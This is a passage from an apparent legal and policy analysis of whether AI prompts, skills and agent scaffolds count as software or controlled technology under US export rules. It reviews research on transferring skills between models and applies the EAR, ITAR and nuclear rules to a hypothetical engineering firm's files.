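The two studies' results differ partly because the researchers chose their material differently. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which raised their average. Han and colleagues tested only software engineering, which models already know well, and they used ten requirements per skill, too few to detect a small effect. SkillsBench is therefore better evidence of how much a well-matched skill can help, while SWE-Skills-Bench is better evidence of the effect of a typical public coding skill.

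### Moving a skill to another model

Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, developed skills by trial and error. A model attempts a batch of tasks, a second model reads the transcripts and proposes a few edits to the skill, and an edit stays only if it raises the score on a separate set of tasks. The finished skills are 300 to 2,000 tokens long. The researchers then gave skills made for GPT-5.4 to two smaller models from the same company, without changes. The last column follows from their scores:

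| Model receiving the skill | Tasks | No skill | Skill made for this model | Skill made for GPT-5.4 | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Spreadsheets | 36.1 | 47.5 | 45.5 | 82% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Spreadsheets | 23.5 | 42.5 | 26.5 | 16% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mathematics | 14.7 | 32.8 | 19.2 | 25% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Mathematics | 23.2 | 27.2 | 28.8 | 140% |

The transferred skill helped every time, but it kept anywhere from 16% to 140% of its original benefit, so an average would be a poor guide to any particular skill.

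A more relevant case for export controls is a skill that goes from a closed model to an open-weight one. Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026), in *WikiSkill*, used a similar method of trial and error, with the addition of a permanent set of notes on what had failed before. They had Google's closed Gemini-3.5-Flash develop skills and gave these to four open-weight models. These are the average scores on four benchmarks, covering mathematics, web search, spreadsheets and long documents:

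| Open-weight model | No skills | Skills it developed itself | Gemini's skills | Gain from Gemini's skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 26.6 | 34.7 | 38.8 | 12.2 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 28.7 | 43.4 | 45.5 | 16.8 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 36.1 | 59.7 | 61.2 | 25.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 39.0 | 52.5 | 52.9 | 13.9 |

Gemini-3.5-Flash averaged 40.4 without skills and 63.7 with its own. With Gemini's skills, Qwen-3.6-27B therefore far outperformed Gemini without skills and nearly matched Gemini with them. But the open-weight models did nearly as well with skills they had developed themselves. Self-written skills failed in SkillsBench but worked here, probably because the models could test each change against scored tasks.

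Skills can also lower a model's performance when they come from another model. A spreadsheet skill that the smallest Qwen model developed cut Gemini's score on spreadsheet tasks from 50.5 to 18.1. The skill was full of workarounds for the small model's mistakes, such as keeping Python commands to a single line, and these stopped Gemini from writing complete scripts.

Conversely, a skill written for a strong model can make a weaker one perform worse. In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested existing skills on weaker models in eight set-ups, and in six the weaker model did worse than with no skill. Anthropic's official spreadsheet skill raised GPT-5.4 from 59.0% to 67.5% but lowered GPT-5.4-mini from 48.0% to 39.5%. The stronger model inspected the file and checked its work without being asked, while the weaker one skipped these steps. When the researchers compared the two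 models' transcripts and added the missing steps to the skill, GPT-5.4-mini reached 51.5%. The open-weight Qwen3.5-4B scored 22.0% with no skill, 15.5% with the original and 26.0% with the adapted one. A recipient may therefore have to adapt a skill before it is useful, and this method of adapting it requires a strong model that can solve some sample tasks.

Open-weight models also differ in how well they follow a skill. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026), Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues at Tessl, a company that runs a skill registry, tested about 500 public skills on roughly 1,000 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.0 out of 100 for following a skill's instructions and GLM 5.1 scored 85.0, but several other models, including Kimi K2.6, scored only 57 to 60.

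Using a skill in a different professional role can matter as much as using it with a different model. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a skill for handling PDF files raised scores by 6.2 to 11.7 points in the role it came from and lowered them by 4.8 to 7.5 points in another.

### A worked example

In *Artifact Distillation*, Ozdayi and Wadhwa (2026) had the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 write notes for other models. Opus solved about 20 practice problems of each of four kinds: sorting words into hidden groups, competition mathematics, spatial puzzles, and matching the columns of two tables whose headings differ. After each problem, it wrote general advice for similar ones. The model using the notes picked them by their one-line descriptions, as an agent picks skills. Writing the notes cost between $0.57 and $1.18 per kind of problem.

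The researchers then gave the notes to Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, and tested it on 119 new problems:

```
Qwen without notes                  73.0
Qwen with Opus's notes              80.0
Opus without notes                  86.9

gap before     86.9 − 73.0 = 13.9
gain           80.0 − 73.0 =  7.0
share of gap closed   7.0 ÷ 13.9 ≈ 50%
```

After Opus removed duplicates and other weak notes, Qwen scored 81.8, which closed about 63% of the gap. But anyone with Opus can use the notes too. With the original set of notes, Opus scored 89.5, which was 9.5 points higher than Qwen's score with the same set.

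Almost all of Qwen's gain came from the table problems, where its score rose from 40.8 to 67.1, compared with 79.7 for Opus. On the other three kinds of problem it gained at most 2.2 points with the original notes. Results for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest that a note helped when it contained a step the model was missing and that step came up often. On the table problems Haiku had been stopping too early, returning 2.2 matches per problem when the correct answer had 3.2, and with the notes it returned 3.2. On the word puzzles the most popular note recommended a check that Haiku already made in 87% of its answers, and Haiku's score did not improve. In mathematics the notes contained new techniques, but few of the test problems needed them.

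All the models ran without extended reasoning, and turning it on might have changed both the gap and the gain. The experiment still shows how easily a closed model can produce text that helps an open one.

### Prompts

An optimised prompt can also work on a model it was not made for. *GEPA* (2025) introduced a method in which a model reads its failures and rewrites the prompt. It tuned prompts on the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B, then used them unchanged on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Mini. They raised the larger model's overall score on six benchmarks by 9 points. Three rival methods that tuned prompts directly on GPT-4.1-Mini raised it by 3.3 to 6.1 points.

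A prompt can raise a benchmark score without making the model more capable. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a locally run DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 85.2% to 90.8%. The improved prompt mostly dealt with presentation. It required the model to give only the final answer and to write exact values instead of decimals, so the automatic marker accepted answers it had previously rejected. These changes would do little to help a foreign user with a real problem to solve. Spreadsheet and document benchmarks also have strict rules about output, so some of the large gains above may have a similar cause.

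### Scaffolds

An agent always needs some scaffold, so the useful comparison is between scaffolds. Several studies found large differences. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of programming tasks in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. It also cites a smaller benchmark on which changing the scaffold moved a single model's score by up to nearly 48 points.

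Later comparisons found much smaller differences between scaffolds. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tested seven models in three scaffolds and repeated runs to measure how much scores vary by chance. On its set of hard tasks, each scaffold was best for some model, and no two scaffolds differed on average. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how well agents organise scattered information, found that the choice of scaffold moved the average score by less than one point in either direction, while its nine models' average scores spanned 27.2 points. *SciWorkBench* (2026) found that the same scaffold helped some models with scientific work and hindered others. The large differences in earlier comparisons may partly reflect scaffolds that were poor or did not suit the model.

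Open-source scaffolds can also do well. In SkillsBench, GPT-5.5 with skills scored 67.3% in the open-source OpenHands and 66.5% in OpenAI's own Codex. But Claude Opus 4.7 scored 61.2% in Anthropic's Claude Code and only 53.1% in OpenHands.

A scaffold tuned for one kind of work can matter much more. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) introduced a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own scaffold and keeps an archive of the useful versions. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the method by having the agent compare several attempts before each change. The open-weight Qwen3.6-35B-A3B went from 50.8% to 93.3% on the Polyglot programming benchmark, with no change to its weights. When the researchers moved the finished scaffold to another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it scored 96.9%. The scaffold works with both models, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score does not by itself show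 how much the scaffold added.

### Whether stronger models gain less

If better models needed less help, any control on these files would become pointless over time. The evidence is mixed. Opus's notes added 7.1 points for Haiku but only 2.6 for Opus itself. But Tang and colleagues found that the average gain from self-developed skills rose with size within the Qwen family, from 12.3 points for the smallest model to 23.9 for the largest. The larger models were better at following long procedures. The average gains that Yang and colleagues found showed no trend across GPT versions, at 16.6 points for GPT-5.2, 12.7 for GPT-5.4 and 23.5 for GPT-5.5.

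According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on skills, skills raised the average score on an earlier version of SkillsBench by 16.2 points, from 24.3%, and on the later version by 16.6 points, from 33.9%. The models in the later version started higher and gained about as much, but the comparison is rough because the tasks and the list of models had both changed.

*Harness-Bench* (2026) compared ten models in seven scaffolds. Models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds on one measure of success, but not when only full marks counted as success.

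As models get stronger, they will probably need fewer instructions for general procedures, so skills that contain only such instructions should matter less. However capable a model is, it cannot supply a company's unpublished test results, so skills that contain them should remain useful.

### Code without weights

BIS argued in 2025 that the code around a model is useless to an adversary without the weights. This is a poor reason to ignore such files, because an adversary can download Qwen-3.6-27B or GLM 5.1 for free, and both models gained about 25 points from skills that others had prepared.

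Controlling prompts, skills and scaffolds might not achieve much. Qwen-3.6-27B did almost as well with skills it had developed itself as with Gemini's. Anyone who has the weights, some practice tasks and a way to score the answers can get much of the same gain without importing a file. A control would hold back only recipients who couldn't produce the file themselves at a reasonable cost.

By this standard, the engineering firm's general coding scaffold is probably the least important of its technical files, because free scaffolds often do about as well. The security-testing skill is harder to judge. On one SkillsBench task about detecting intrusions, agents succeeded 81.5% of the time with skills and never without them, but detecting intrusions is defensive work. The turbine-blade skill is the most likely to matter abroad, because a foreign team with an open-weight model could not rediscover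 its rules by trial and error on a computer unless it had a reliable way to tell a good blade from a bad one.

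## Whether a prompt, skill or scaffold is software under the export rules

A skill about turbine blades could help a foreign team, but BIS can require a licence for it only if it counts as a commodity, software or technology. Commodities are articles, materials and supplies, so an electronic file falls under the rules only if it is software or technology.

Whether a prompt is software matters a lot for the engineering firm's contract-review prompt, which contains no engineering. If the prompt is software, it is subject to the EAR for as long as the firm keeps it private, and the limits on embargoed countries and prohibited recipients apply. If not, it is probably information that BIS does not regulate. Classifying the turbine-blade skill as software would also make 9D004.f, the entry on cooling-passage software, relevant.

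### The definitions

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, the glossary of the EAR, defines software as one or more "programs" or "microprograms" that are "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". (Microprograms are low-level instructions inside a processor.) A file on a laptop or server is fixed in this sense.

A program is "a sequence of instructions to carry out a process". The instructions must be "in, or convertible into, a form executable by an electronic computer".

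Source code is "a convenient expression of one or more processes" that a "programming system" can turn into a form that equipment can execute. Object code is the executable form that the programming system produces by compiling source code.

A scaffold is clearly a program, because its loop is a sequence of instructions, written in a programming language, that a computer runs. It is software whether the firm sends it abroad as source code or in compiled form. Sharing it with a foreign employee in the United States can be a deemed export only if the firm shares the source code.

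The scripts in a skill are programs too. The definition has no minimum length, so a ten-line Python file that calculates the temperature of a blade wall is a program. A table of alloy data in the same folder is not a program because it contains no instructions, although it may be technology.

### Instructions in ordinary language

The prose in a skill is harder to classify, and so is a prompt on its own. Suppose the turbine-blade skill has the agent calculate the metal temperature at each point along the blade, widen the cooling passage wherever the metal is too hot, and repeat until every point is within the limit. This is a sequence of instructions to carry out a process, with a condition and a loop, and it would be a program if it were written in Python. The question is whether the English version is "convertible into" a form a computer can execute.

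There is a respectable argument that a prompt, skill or scaffold is software. The definition of a program does not mention programming languages. The same glossary defines a "part program", a set of instructions for a machine tool, and requires those instructions to be "in a language and in a format required" for automatic control. The drafters could have put a similar condition into the definition of a program, but they didn't.

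The argument also fits how agents work. When an agent reaches the instruction to recalculate, it requests the calculation, the scaffold runs it, and the agent goes on to the next step. Someone who saw only the results might not know whether a script or a paragraph of English had directed the work. People commonly run Python scripts without compiling them into a separate file, so it makes no difference that nobody compiles the paragraph into one. A coding agent can also turn the paragraph into a working script in a minute or so, which is conversion in the everyday sense.

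An input to a fixed program can itself be a program. A Python script is input to a fixed program, the interpreter, and everyone agrees that the script is a program. It is therefore not enough to argue that a prompt is only data because the computer executes the same multiplications and additions whatever the prompt contains, and the prompt supplies only some of the numbers.

A better reply is that the rules of Python determine what each line does, so any two correct interpreters will carry out the same process. English has no such rules to determine how far to widen a passage when a prompt says only to widen it. One model may add five percent, and another may first reply with a question about the manufacturing limits. Which process the prompt stands for therefore depends on the particular model, which also supplies much of that process. Randomness doesn't explain this difference, because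 ordinary programs can use random numbers too, and an operator can set a model to choose the likeliest next token every time.

The definition of source code supports this reply. The EAR define source code as instructions that a programming system, such as a compiler, can turn into executable object code. A model that follows a prompt never produces an executable version of it. A coding agent that writes a script does produce executable code, but the script is a new program, with choices that were not in the prompt. A human programmer working from a specification does the same, and nobody calls the specification a program for that reason.

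The EAR also distinguish specifications from software. They treat information necessary for developing software as technology, which the control list puts in a different product group. If a text became a program as soon as someone could write code from it, flow charts and design documents would be software too, and there would be little reason to have the other group for them. US defence procurement rules include such material in their definition of software. DAU's *What is Computer Software?*, a guide from the US military's training body for procurement staff, gives a two-part definition whose second part expressly includes design details, algorithms and flow charts that would enable someone to produce the program. The EAR definition has no similar provision. This difference is modest support at best for excluding specifications from the EAR definition, since the procurement definition exists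 to settle what contractors must deliver.

The broad reading also has the odd consequence that a text could become software without being changed. An engine manual from 1990 would have become software in the last few years, when models became able to follow it. A cookbook would become software once a kitchen robot could use it. An exporter could not classify a text just by examining it, and would also need to know what the best models available at the time could do with it.

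The text therefore better supports the narrow reading, in which ordinary prose is not a program, even when its author wrote it for a model. This reading is not certain, because the wording is older than language models and "convertible" has no express limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could also argue that numbered steps in a file that only agents will read are closer to a script than to a manual. A firm can ask BIS to classify its prompt, and under the rules for such requests BIS replies with either a list entry or EAR99. That reply would settle whether an entry describes the prompt, but might not settle whether the prompt is an item at all.

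Many real files mix prose with code, and the narrow reading does not let a firm hide one inside the other:

- If SKILL.md contains commands for the agent to run, those lines are source code, just as they would be in a separate script.
- Some scaffolds read a workflow file that lists steps, conditions and loops in a strict format, and ordinary code executes it by fixed rules. Such a file is a program even if some of the steps contain English prompts.
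- A prompt that a programmer has pasted into a scaffold's source code travels as part of that software. If someone copies the text out into a document, the document is prose again.

### Why being software settles little

Even if BIS treated every prompt as software, most prompts would need no licence for most destinations, because they would be EAR99. The control list has entries for software with particular functions, such as certain hacking tools and a kind of AI image analysis, but it has no general entry for software that lets a model act.

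The turbine-blade skill is different because 9D004.f describes a function that its scripts may perform. The entry covers only software "specially designed" for that function. Under the EAR's definition, software qualifies if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the function. It is excluded if its developers made it as general-purpose software, without knowing that it would be used with a particular product or type of product. The firm must show this with documents from the time of development, not a later statement.

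A script that engineers wrote to size cooling passages very likely falls under the entry. A general program for calculating heat flow very likely does not, even if engineers use it on blades every day. The firm's wall-temperature script is between the two. It calculates a temperature and leaves the passage design to someone else, which is an argument that the entry doesn't cover it. But if the firm wrote it as a step in its passage-design procedure, and its project documents describe it that way, the firm should assume the entry covers it.

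On the narrow reading, 9D004.f does not cover the written procedure, so a firm that deletes the scripts and sends only the text has no software to classify, although it may well still be sending controlled technology. On the broad reading, the entry would cover SKILL.md itself.

### How publishers classify agent code

Companies that sell software abroad often publish tables of their products' export classifications. These tables show how exporters classify agent products in practice, and most of the classifications concern encryption.

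Microsoft's *Exporting* page has a long table of products. The company says that its software typically falls into one of four classes: 5D002 and 5D992, which are both entries for encryption software, EAR99, or not subject to the EAR. These are some of its classifications:

| Product | What it is | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio | Tool for building agents | EAR99 |
| Power Virtual Agent | Older tool for building chatbots | 5D992.c |
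| Copilot for Microsoft 365 | Assistant for office work | EAR99 |
| Copilot for PowerBI | Assistant for data analysis | 5D992.c |
| Visual Studio Code | Code editor | EAR99 |
| Word | Word processor | 5D992.c |
| Azure Open AI | Hosted access to models | Not subject to the EAR |

A tool for building agents is therefore in the unlisted class, while a word processor has a list entry. This makes sense if Microsoft is sorting products by encryption, since Word can encrypt documents, but not if it is sorting them by what they can do for an adversary. Microsoft says products in 5D992.c, the entry for mass-market encryption, can go to any non-embargoed country without a further licence, so the difference is small in practice.

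IBM sorts its software into 39 classes, and 23 of them fall under 5D002 or 5D992. None of the 39 is for AI or agents, but some are for other functions, such as analysing voice prints and controlling machine tools. A program's function therefore affects its classification where the control list has an entry for that function. Databricks' *Export Control Classification Number List* puts the company's whole data and AI platform under 5D002.c.1, with a licence exception for encryption.

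Open-source foundations do much the same. The Apache Software Foundation records a classification only for products that fall under 5D002 or 5D992, and marks everything else "Not determined" or leaves it out. The Linux Foundation's 2019 notice to the government for Angel, a machine-learning project, lists it under 5D002. Both foundations publish their source code, which generally takes it outside the EAR. But the Linux Foundation's *Understanding US Export Controls with Open Source Projects* warns that a company that builds a closed product from this code has to assess the product for itself.

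The engineering firm could have two versions of its coding scaffold that write the same code and fix the same bugs. One works with a downloaded model on the same computer and keeps its notes as plain text. The other encrypts its notes and its connection to a hosted model. The version without encryption is EAR99, while the other may fall under an encryption entry. The firm's programmers could return that version to EAR99 by removing the encryption, though this would make it less secure.

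The tables show how exporters classify their products, and BIS has not necessarily agreed with them. Microsoft's table has a column for the reference numbers of formal government classifications, with a number for Word but none for any Copilot product. The tables also cover whole products, so they do not show how a company would classify a skill or prompt sent separately.

### Software licence keys as a precedent

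The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already decided how to treat one kind of short text that makes something else usable, the software licence key. A key may be only 25 characters long, and it is useless without its program. In December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added a paragraph on such keys to the EAR. BIS was particularly concerned with tools for designing advanced chips.

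A key that lets someone use software or hardware, or renews an existing licence to use it, now has the same classification as the software or hardware. For hardware, BIS explained that the key falls under the matching software entry, so a key for hardware in 5A992 is in 5D992. If the exporter needs an export licence for the software, it also needs one for the key. An export licence for the software covers the key too, unless the licence's terms exclude it.

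Suppose a foreign company buys American chip-design software with a key that expires each year. BIS then adds the company to the Entity List of organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. The software is already on the company's computers, but the American seller now needs a licence to send the next key.

A prompt can resemble a key that unlocks a program. In Ozdayi and Wadhwa's experiment, for example, written notes kept Claude Haiku 4.5 from stopping too early on the table problems. The model already had the ability, and a little text brought it out. If the law treats a key as equivalent to the program it unlocks, perhaps it should treat such a prompt as equivalent to the model.

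The comparison is weak because a person who has a model can already use it. The prompt only makes the model perform better at something, so it is closer to a key that switches on an extra feature in a product that already works. A note to the new paragraph in the current Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations excludes keys that unlock "dormant functionality", though adding a feature may change how the exporter has to classify the product. BIS explained that its existing policies for such keys vary by category and that it did not mean to change them.

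It would also be unclear which product's classification a prompt should take. A seller makes a key for one program, which checks it, but many prompts and skills work with several models, including some their authors never tried. An exporter would have to choose among the classifications of the model the author had in mind, the model the customer has, and the most strictly controlled model that could use the text.

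Keys also contain no expertise, so nobody learns to design a chip by reading the key to a chip-design program. The rules in the turbine-blade skill, however, are useful because of what the firm's engineers worked out, and a person could use them without a model. Treating the skill as a key would wrongly give it the model's classification.

Even if BIS did treat prompts as keys, a prompt for a private American model would normally be EAR99 at present, because the model itself is. Even while 4E091 was on the list, the paragraph on keys might not have applied to weights, because it covers keys to software and hardware, and BIS had listed weights as technology.

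An older rule that does fit weights covers "access information", such as passwords and decryption keys, that opens encrypted technology or software. An exporter that would need a licence to send the technology needs a comparable one to send the password if it knows that the recipient will use the password to obtain the technology without authorisation. The rule could cover a company that posted encrypted weights abroad and later emailed the decryption key, if the weights required a licence. It would not apply to a prompt, because a prompt does not decrypt anything.

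A developer could still close most of these gaps by training a model to refuse all work until the input contains a secret phrase, and selling the phrase to customers each year. The phrase would differ from a licence key only in format, and it should not matter that customers type it into the prompt. If the model did ordinary work without the phrase and needed it only to become good at, say, finding software vulnerabilities, the exclusion for dormant features would apply instead.

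BIS may extend the paragraph, since it asked for comments on whether to address other kinds of keys and access controls. For now, the note on dormant features matters more to the engineering firm, whose coding scaffold may be EAR99 when exported alone. If the firm ships the scaffold with the turbine-blade scripts already installed, it is exporting a product with a new function and has to check that function against 9D004.f before relying on the old classification.

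## Whether a prompt or skill is controlled technology or technical data

The written procedure and design rules in the engineering firm's turbine-blade skill are probably not software, but BIS can still require a licence for them if they count as technology.

### Information "required" for a listed item

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines technology as information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. The information can take any form, such as a conversation, a drawing, a table, a manual, an electronic file or what a visitor learns by looking at a machine. The definition does not depend on who wrote the information or whether a person or a program will read it, so a rule in a skill has the same status as the same rule in a printed manual.

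Much of the information that fits this definition is EAR99, because the General Technology Note limits the controls in each category of the list to technology "required" for the development, production or use of a listed item. The note appears in BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 774—General Technology and Software Notes*. BIS's *Scope of the General Technology Note in the Export Administration Regulations* (2014), a reply to an exporter, confirmed that this limit applies to every technology entry, including entries that do not contain the word "required".

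Technology is "required" only if it is "peculiarly responsible" for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance, characteristics or functions. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a product that is controlled only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. A manufacturer can reach at most 399 MHz with methods A, B and C, but can reach 400 MHz or more by adding methods D and E. Only D and E are required technology, although the manufacturer uses all five to make the faster product.

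The example leaves open whether D and E would still be required if a competitor could reach 400 MHz another way. They probably would be, because otherwise, if there were two competing methods, neither would be controlled.

For a prompt or skill, these provisions come down to three questions:

1. Which item on the control list does the information concern?
2. Is the information for an activity that the technology entry covers, such as the item's development or production?
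3. Is the information peculiarly responsible for the feature that puts the item on the list?

If the answer to any of them is no, the entry does not cover the information.

### What counts as "use"

"Use" has a narrower meaning in the EAR than in ordinary speech: operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing. In 2004, the Commerce Department's inspector general recommended changing "and" to "or". BIS asked for public comments on this and other proposals, received 311, and decided to keep "and". It confirmed in a Federal Register notice (2006) that information must cover all six activities to need a licence as "use" technology.

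BIS explained that someone who knew about all six would know enough to copy or improve the item. The definition dates from the Cold War, when Western governments worried that the Eastern Bloc would reverse-engineer their equipment. If the definition had joined the six with "or" instead of "and", a foreign student who only operated a controlled instrument in an American laboratory could have needed a licence.

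An archived BIS page, *Deemed Exports FAQs*, adds that "use" technology is probably EAR99 if it would not let an operator copy the item or improve its design. This does not apply if operating the item is directly related to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or to missiles.

A skill that only tells an agent how to run a controlled machine is therefore not "use" technology. But some entries list activities such as operation or repair individually, and information about just one of them may be controlled.

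### The turbine-blade skill

Entry 9E003 on the control list covers engine technology. According to the eCFR, paragraph a.5 covers technology required for the development or production of cooled turbine blades designed for gas at 1,420 °C or more. Paragraph a.1 covers the same kind of technology for blades cast from certain alloys that withstand heavy loads at 1,000 °C for more than 400 hours.

Suppose the firm's skill is for cooled blades that work in gas at 1,450 °C. Such a blade is the kind of item a.5 describes, and designing it is part of its development. The answer to the third question depends on the individual rules in the skill. If three of them are enough to design a blade for 1,380 °C, and two more about the shape of the cooling passages raise the temperature limit to 1,450 °C, a.5 covers those two.

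The two rules would remain controlled even if the firm used them for a less demanding blade, because the General Technology Note keeps required technology under control even when it also applies to a product with a lower level of control.

The skill might contain several kinds of information:

| Information in the skill | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A general formula for heat flow through metal | 9E003 does not cover it |
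| Passage rules that allow a blade to run at 1,450 °C | 9E003.a.5 |
| The same passage rules, applied to a blade for 1,300 °C | Still 9E003.a.5 |
| A specification for software that designs cooling passages | 9E001 |
| Instructions for replacing a complete engine module | Excluded |

The fourth row concerns specifications. Entry 9E001 covers technology for developing the software in several other entries, including 9D004, which lists cooling-passage software. If the skill's procedure is detailed enough for a coding agent to write such software from it, it may fall under 9E001 even though it is not software itself.

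Rewriting a rule as code may not exempt it from control either. Another paragraph of 9E003 covers technology for the computers that regulate an engine's thrust, including the source code of their control algorithms, so the list does not always separate software from technology.

BIS's *§ 742.14 Significant items* is unusually broad in requiring a licence to send technology for the hottest parts of commercial aircraft engines anywhere except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The firm would need a licence to email the two rules to an office in Germany, or to let an engineer in Ohio who is a German citizen on a work visa read them. BIS does not let exporters use its Strategic Trade Authorization, a licence exception mainly for allied countries, for this blade technology.

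The firm could split the skill, keep the controlled rules at home and send the rest. It would have to check every file, because a table of alloy data could fall under a.1 even if nothing in it concerned cooling.

### Part programs for machine tools

An exporter might think that instructions for an AI model should be free of control because the model can do many kinds of work. Manufacturers already use general-purpose machines that follow instructions. A computer-controlled laser cutter can make a bracket or an engine part, depending on its part program, the file of instructions that directs it.

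Paragraph c of 9E003, as eCFR sets it out, covers technology required for manufacturing certain small cooling holes in engine parts that incorporate listed technology, such as the blades above. It mentions lasers, water jets and two electrical processes as ways to make the holes. Take a hole that is 4 mm long, 0.6 mm across at its narrowest point and widens towards the blade's surface:

```
                       This hole                Limit
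Narrowest area         π × 0.3² ≈ 0.28 mm²      under 0.45 mm²
Length ÷ √area         4 ÷ √0.28 ≈ 7.5          over 4.52
Angle to the surface   20°                      25° or less
```

The hole meets all three conditions, so a part program with settings the firm worked out specially to make it is likely to be controlled technology. Routine commands in the same file, such as one that returns the laser to its starting position, are not peculiarly responsible for the hole.

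If the hole met the surface at 35°, different limits would apply, and the paragraph would not cover it because its narrowest area, 0.28 mm², would have to be under 0.12 mm². The laser and the part program's format would be the same in both cases, but only the program for the 20° hole would need a licence under this paragraph.

The same reasoning applies to a skill. A model's wide range of uses doesn't exempt a skill that contains instructions for making a listed part, and a skill doesn't become controlled just because the model could also help with weapons.

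A part program usually reveals less than the turbine skill. The EAR call production technology "build-to-print" if a capable manufacturer can make the part from drawings without learning the design methods or needing the supplier's help. The skill contains the design methods, so it would also help a recipient design a new blade.

### The contract prompt and the coding scaffold

The contract-review prompt fails the first test for being controlled, because reviewing a contract is not part of developing, producing or using anything on the control list.

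The prompt could still be EAR99 technology if it met the general definition. That definition covers operation, and a private AI model is an item subject to the EAR, so BIS could argue that the prompt is information for operating the model. But the definition requires the information to be *necessary*, and the model runs without this prompt. Instructions for installing the model would fit the definition better. If the prompt is neither technology nor software, it is outside the EAR, and the firm does not have to classify it.

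The coding scaffold is software, but its source code and manual also contain information about using a model, such as how to format a tool request. That information isn't controlled technology either, because no control list entry has named AI models since 4E091 was repealed.

When 4E091 was on the list, it covered only the weights, not information about using them, so it probably would not have applied to the scaffold.

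Even if BIS had used the General Technology Note to extend the control, the scaffold would have had trouble meeting the test. Nobody overhauls or refurbishes a file of weights, so it is hard to see how information could cover all six activities. The weights were controlled because of the amount of computation used to train them, and a scaffold that works with many models is not responsible for that. An unpublished recipe for training such a model would have been a more plausible candidate, because it is information for developing the model, but 4E091 did not list training recipes either.

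Some specialised models and scaffolds may fall under entries for other items. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says the software and technology entries on dual-use lists may cover AI models, algorithms and training data. The firm would have to check the engine entries if it wrote a scaffold specially for designing listed turbine blades, but its general coding scaffold has no such purpose.

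The firm's security-testing skill depends mainly on the entries for hacking tools, some of which cover technology as well as software.

### Weapons data and the Roth case

The turbine-blade skill may fall under the State Department's ITAR instead of BIS's controls. According to eCFR, ITAR covers technology for an engine's hottest parts if it was designed specifically for military use or developed mainly with Defense Department funding. Two skills with nearly the same text could therefore need licences from different departments, depending on who funded the work.

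The ITAR counterpart to controlled technology is technical data, which eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* defines as information required for the design, development, production, operation, repair or modification of defence articles, among other activities. Because the list uses "or", instructions that only concern operating a weapon can qualify. The definition also includes software directly related to defence articles, so the firm would gain little by arguing that a skill is software rather than information. It excludes general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, information in the public domain, and basic descriptions of what a defence article does.

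The ITAR also control defence services, which eCFR's *§ 120.32 Defense service* defines to include assisting or training foreign persons, in the US or abroad, in the design, production or use of defence articles. A US engineer who adapts a skill for a foreign missile maker, watches how the agent performs and corrects the instructions is probably providing a defence service, even if each instruction is ordinary engineering. Selling the same general skill to every customer is much less like assistance with a weapon.

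The best-known prosecution is that of John Roth, an electrical engineering professor at the University of Tennessee. He was a consultant on a US Air Force project to control the flight of small military drones with plasma actuators, which use electrically charged gas to change the airflow over a wing. According to the appeal court's opinion, *USA v. John Roth, et al* (Martin, 2011), Roth let a Chinese graduate student see weekly project reports and gave an Iranian student access to a paper containing project data.

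The university's export control officer told Roth that the data was export controlled and he could not take any of it abroad. In May 2006, Roth went to China to lecture. He took a printed weekly report, a flash drive with other reports, and a laptop with a proposal for another weapons project. The proposal included controlled information from Boeing. Nobody opened the electronic files during the trip. Roth also had the Chinese student send him a paper with project data through a Chinese professor's email address.

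Roth argued that the data was not yet subject to the ITAR, because the project would test the actuators on a commercially available aircraft before putting them on a military one. The court rejected this and held that the controls apply to every stage of a project whose final aim is a defence article. It also held that prosecutors need to prove only that the defendant knew the export was unlawful, not that he knew the item was on the Munitions List.

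A jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, 15 counts of illegal export and one count of wire fraud, and the appeals court upheld all the convictions. The Justice Department announced that he would serve four years in prison, followed by two years of supervised release.

The case shows that carrying a skill abroad on a laptop can be a crime even if nobody opens the file. A skill written for a military drone would also remain technical data while engineers tested it on a civilian one. But Roth had clear warnings, and the project's contract had identified many of the reports as controlled, so the case gives less guidance on a skill that its owner honestly believes is ordinary engineering.

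### Nuclear assistance and reactor simulations

The Department of Energy also controls, under 10 CFR Part 810, transfers of technology and help such as training and consulting for foreign nuclear reactors and for plants that make or process nuclear fuel. Part 810 defines technical data to include certain computer codes as well as drawings and manuals. Many transfers to partner countries have a general authorisation, while others need specific approval from the Secretary of Energy.

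An exporter of reactor simulations has to look at the small input files as well as the large program. The program solves general equations, such as those for how neutrons move through materials, and some such programs are also useful for medical physics or radiation shielding. An input file describes a particular reactor, such as the arrangement of its fuel and the flow of its coolant. An input file with an unpublished reactor design could be controlled technical data even if the program that reads it is not.

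If a skill contained unpublished rules for arranging fuel in a reactor core, its owner would also have to consider whether Part 810 applies before sending it abroad, whichever model or simulation program the recipient used.

### Whether AI output can be controlled technology

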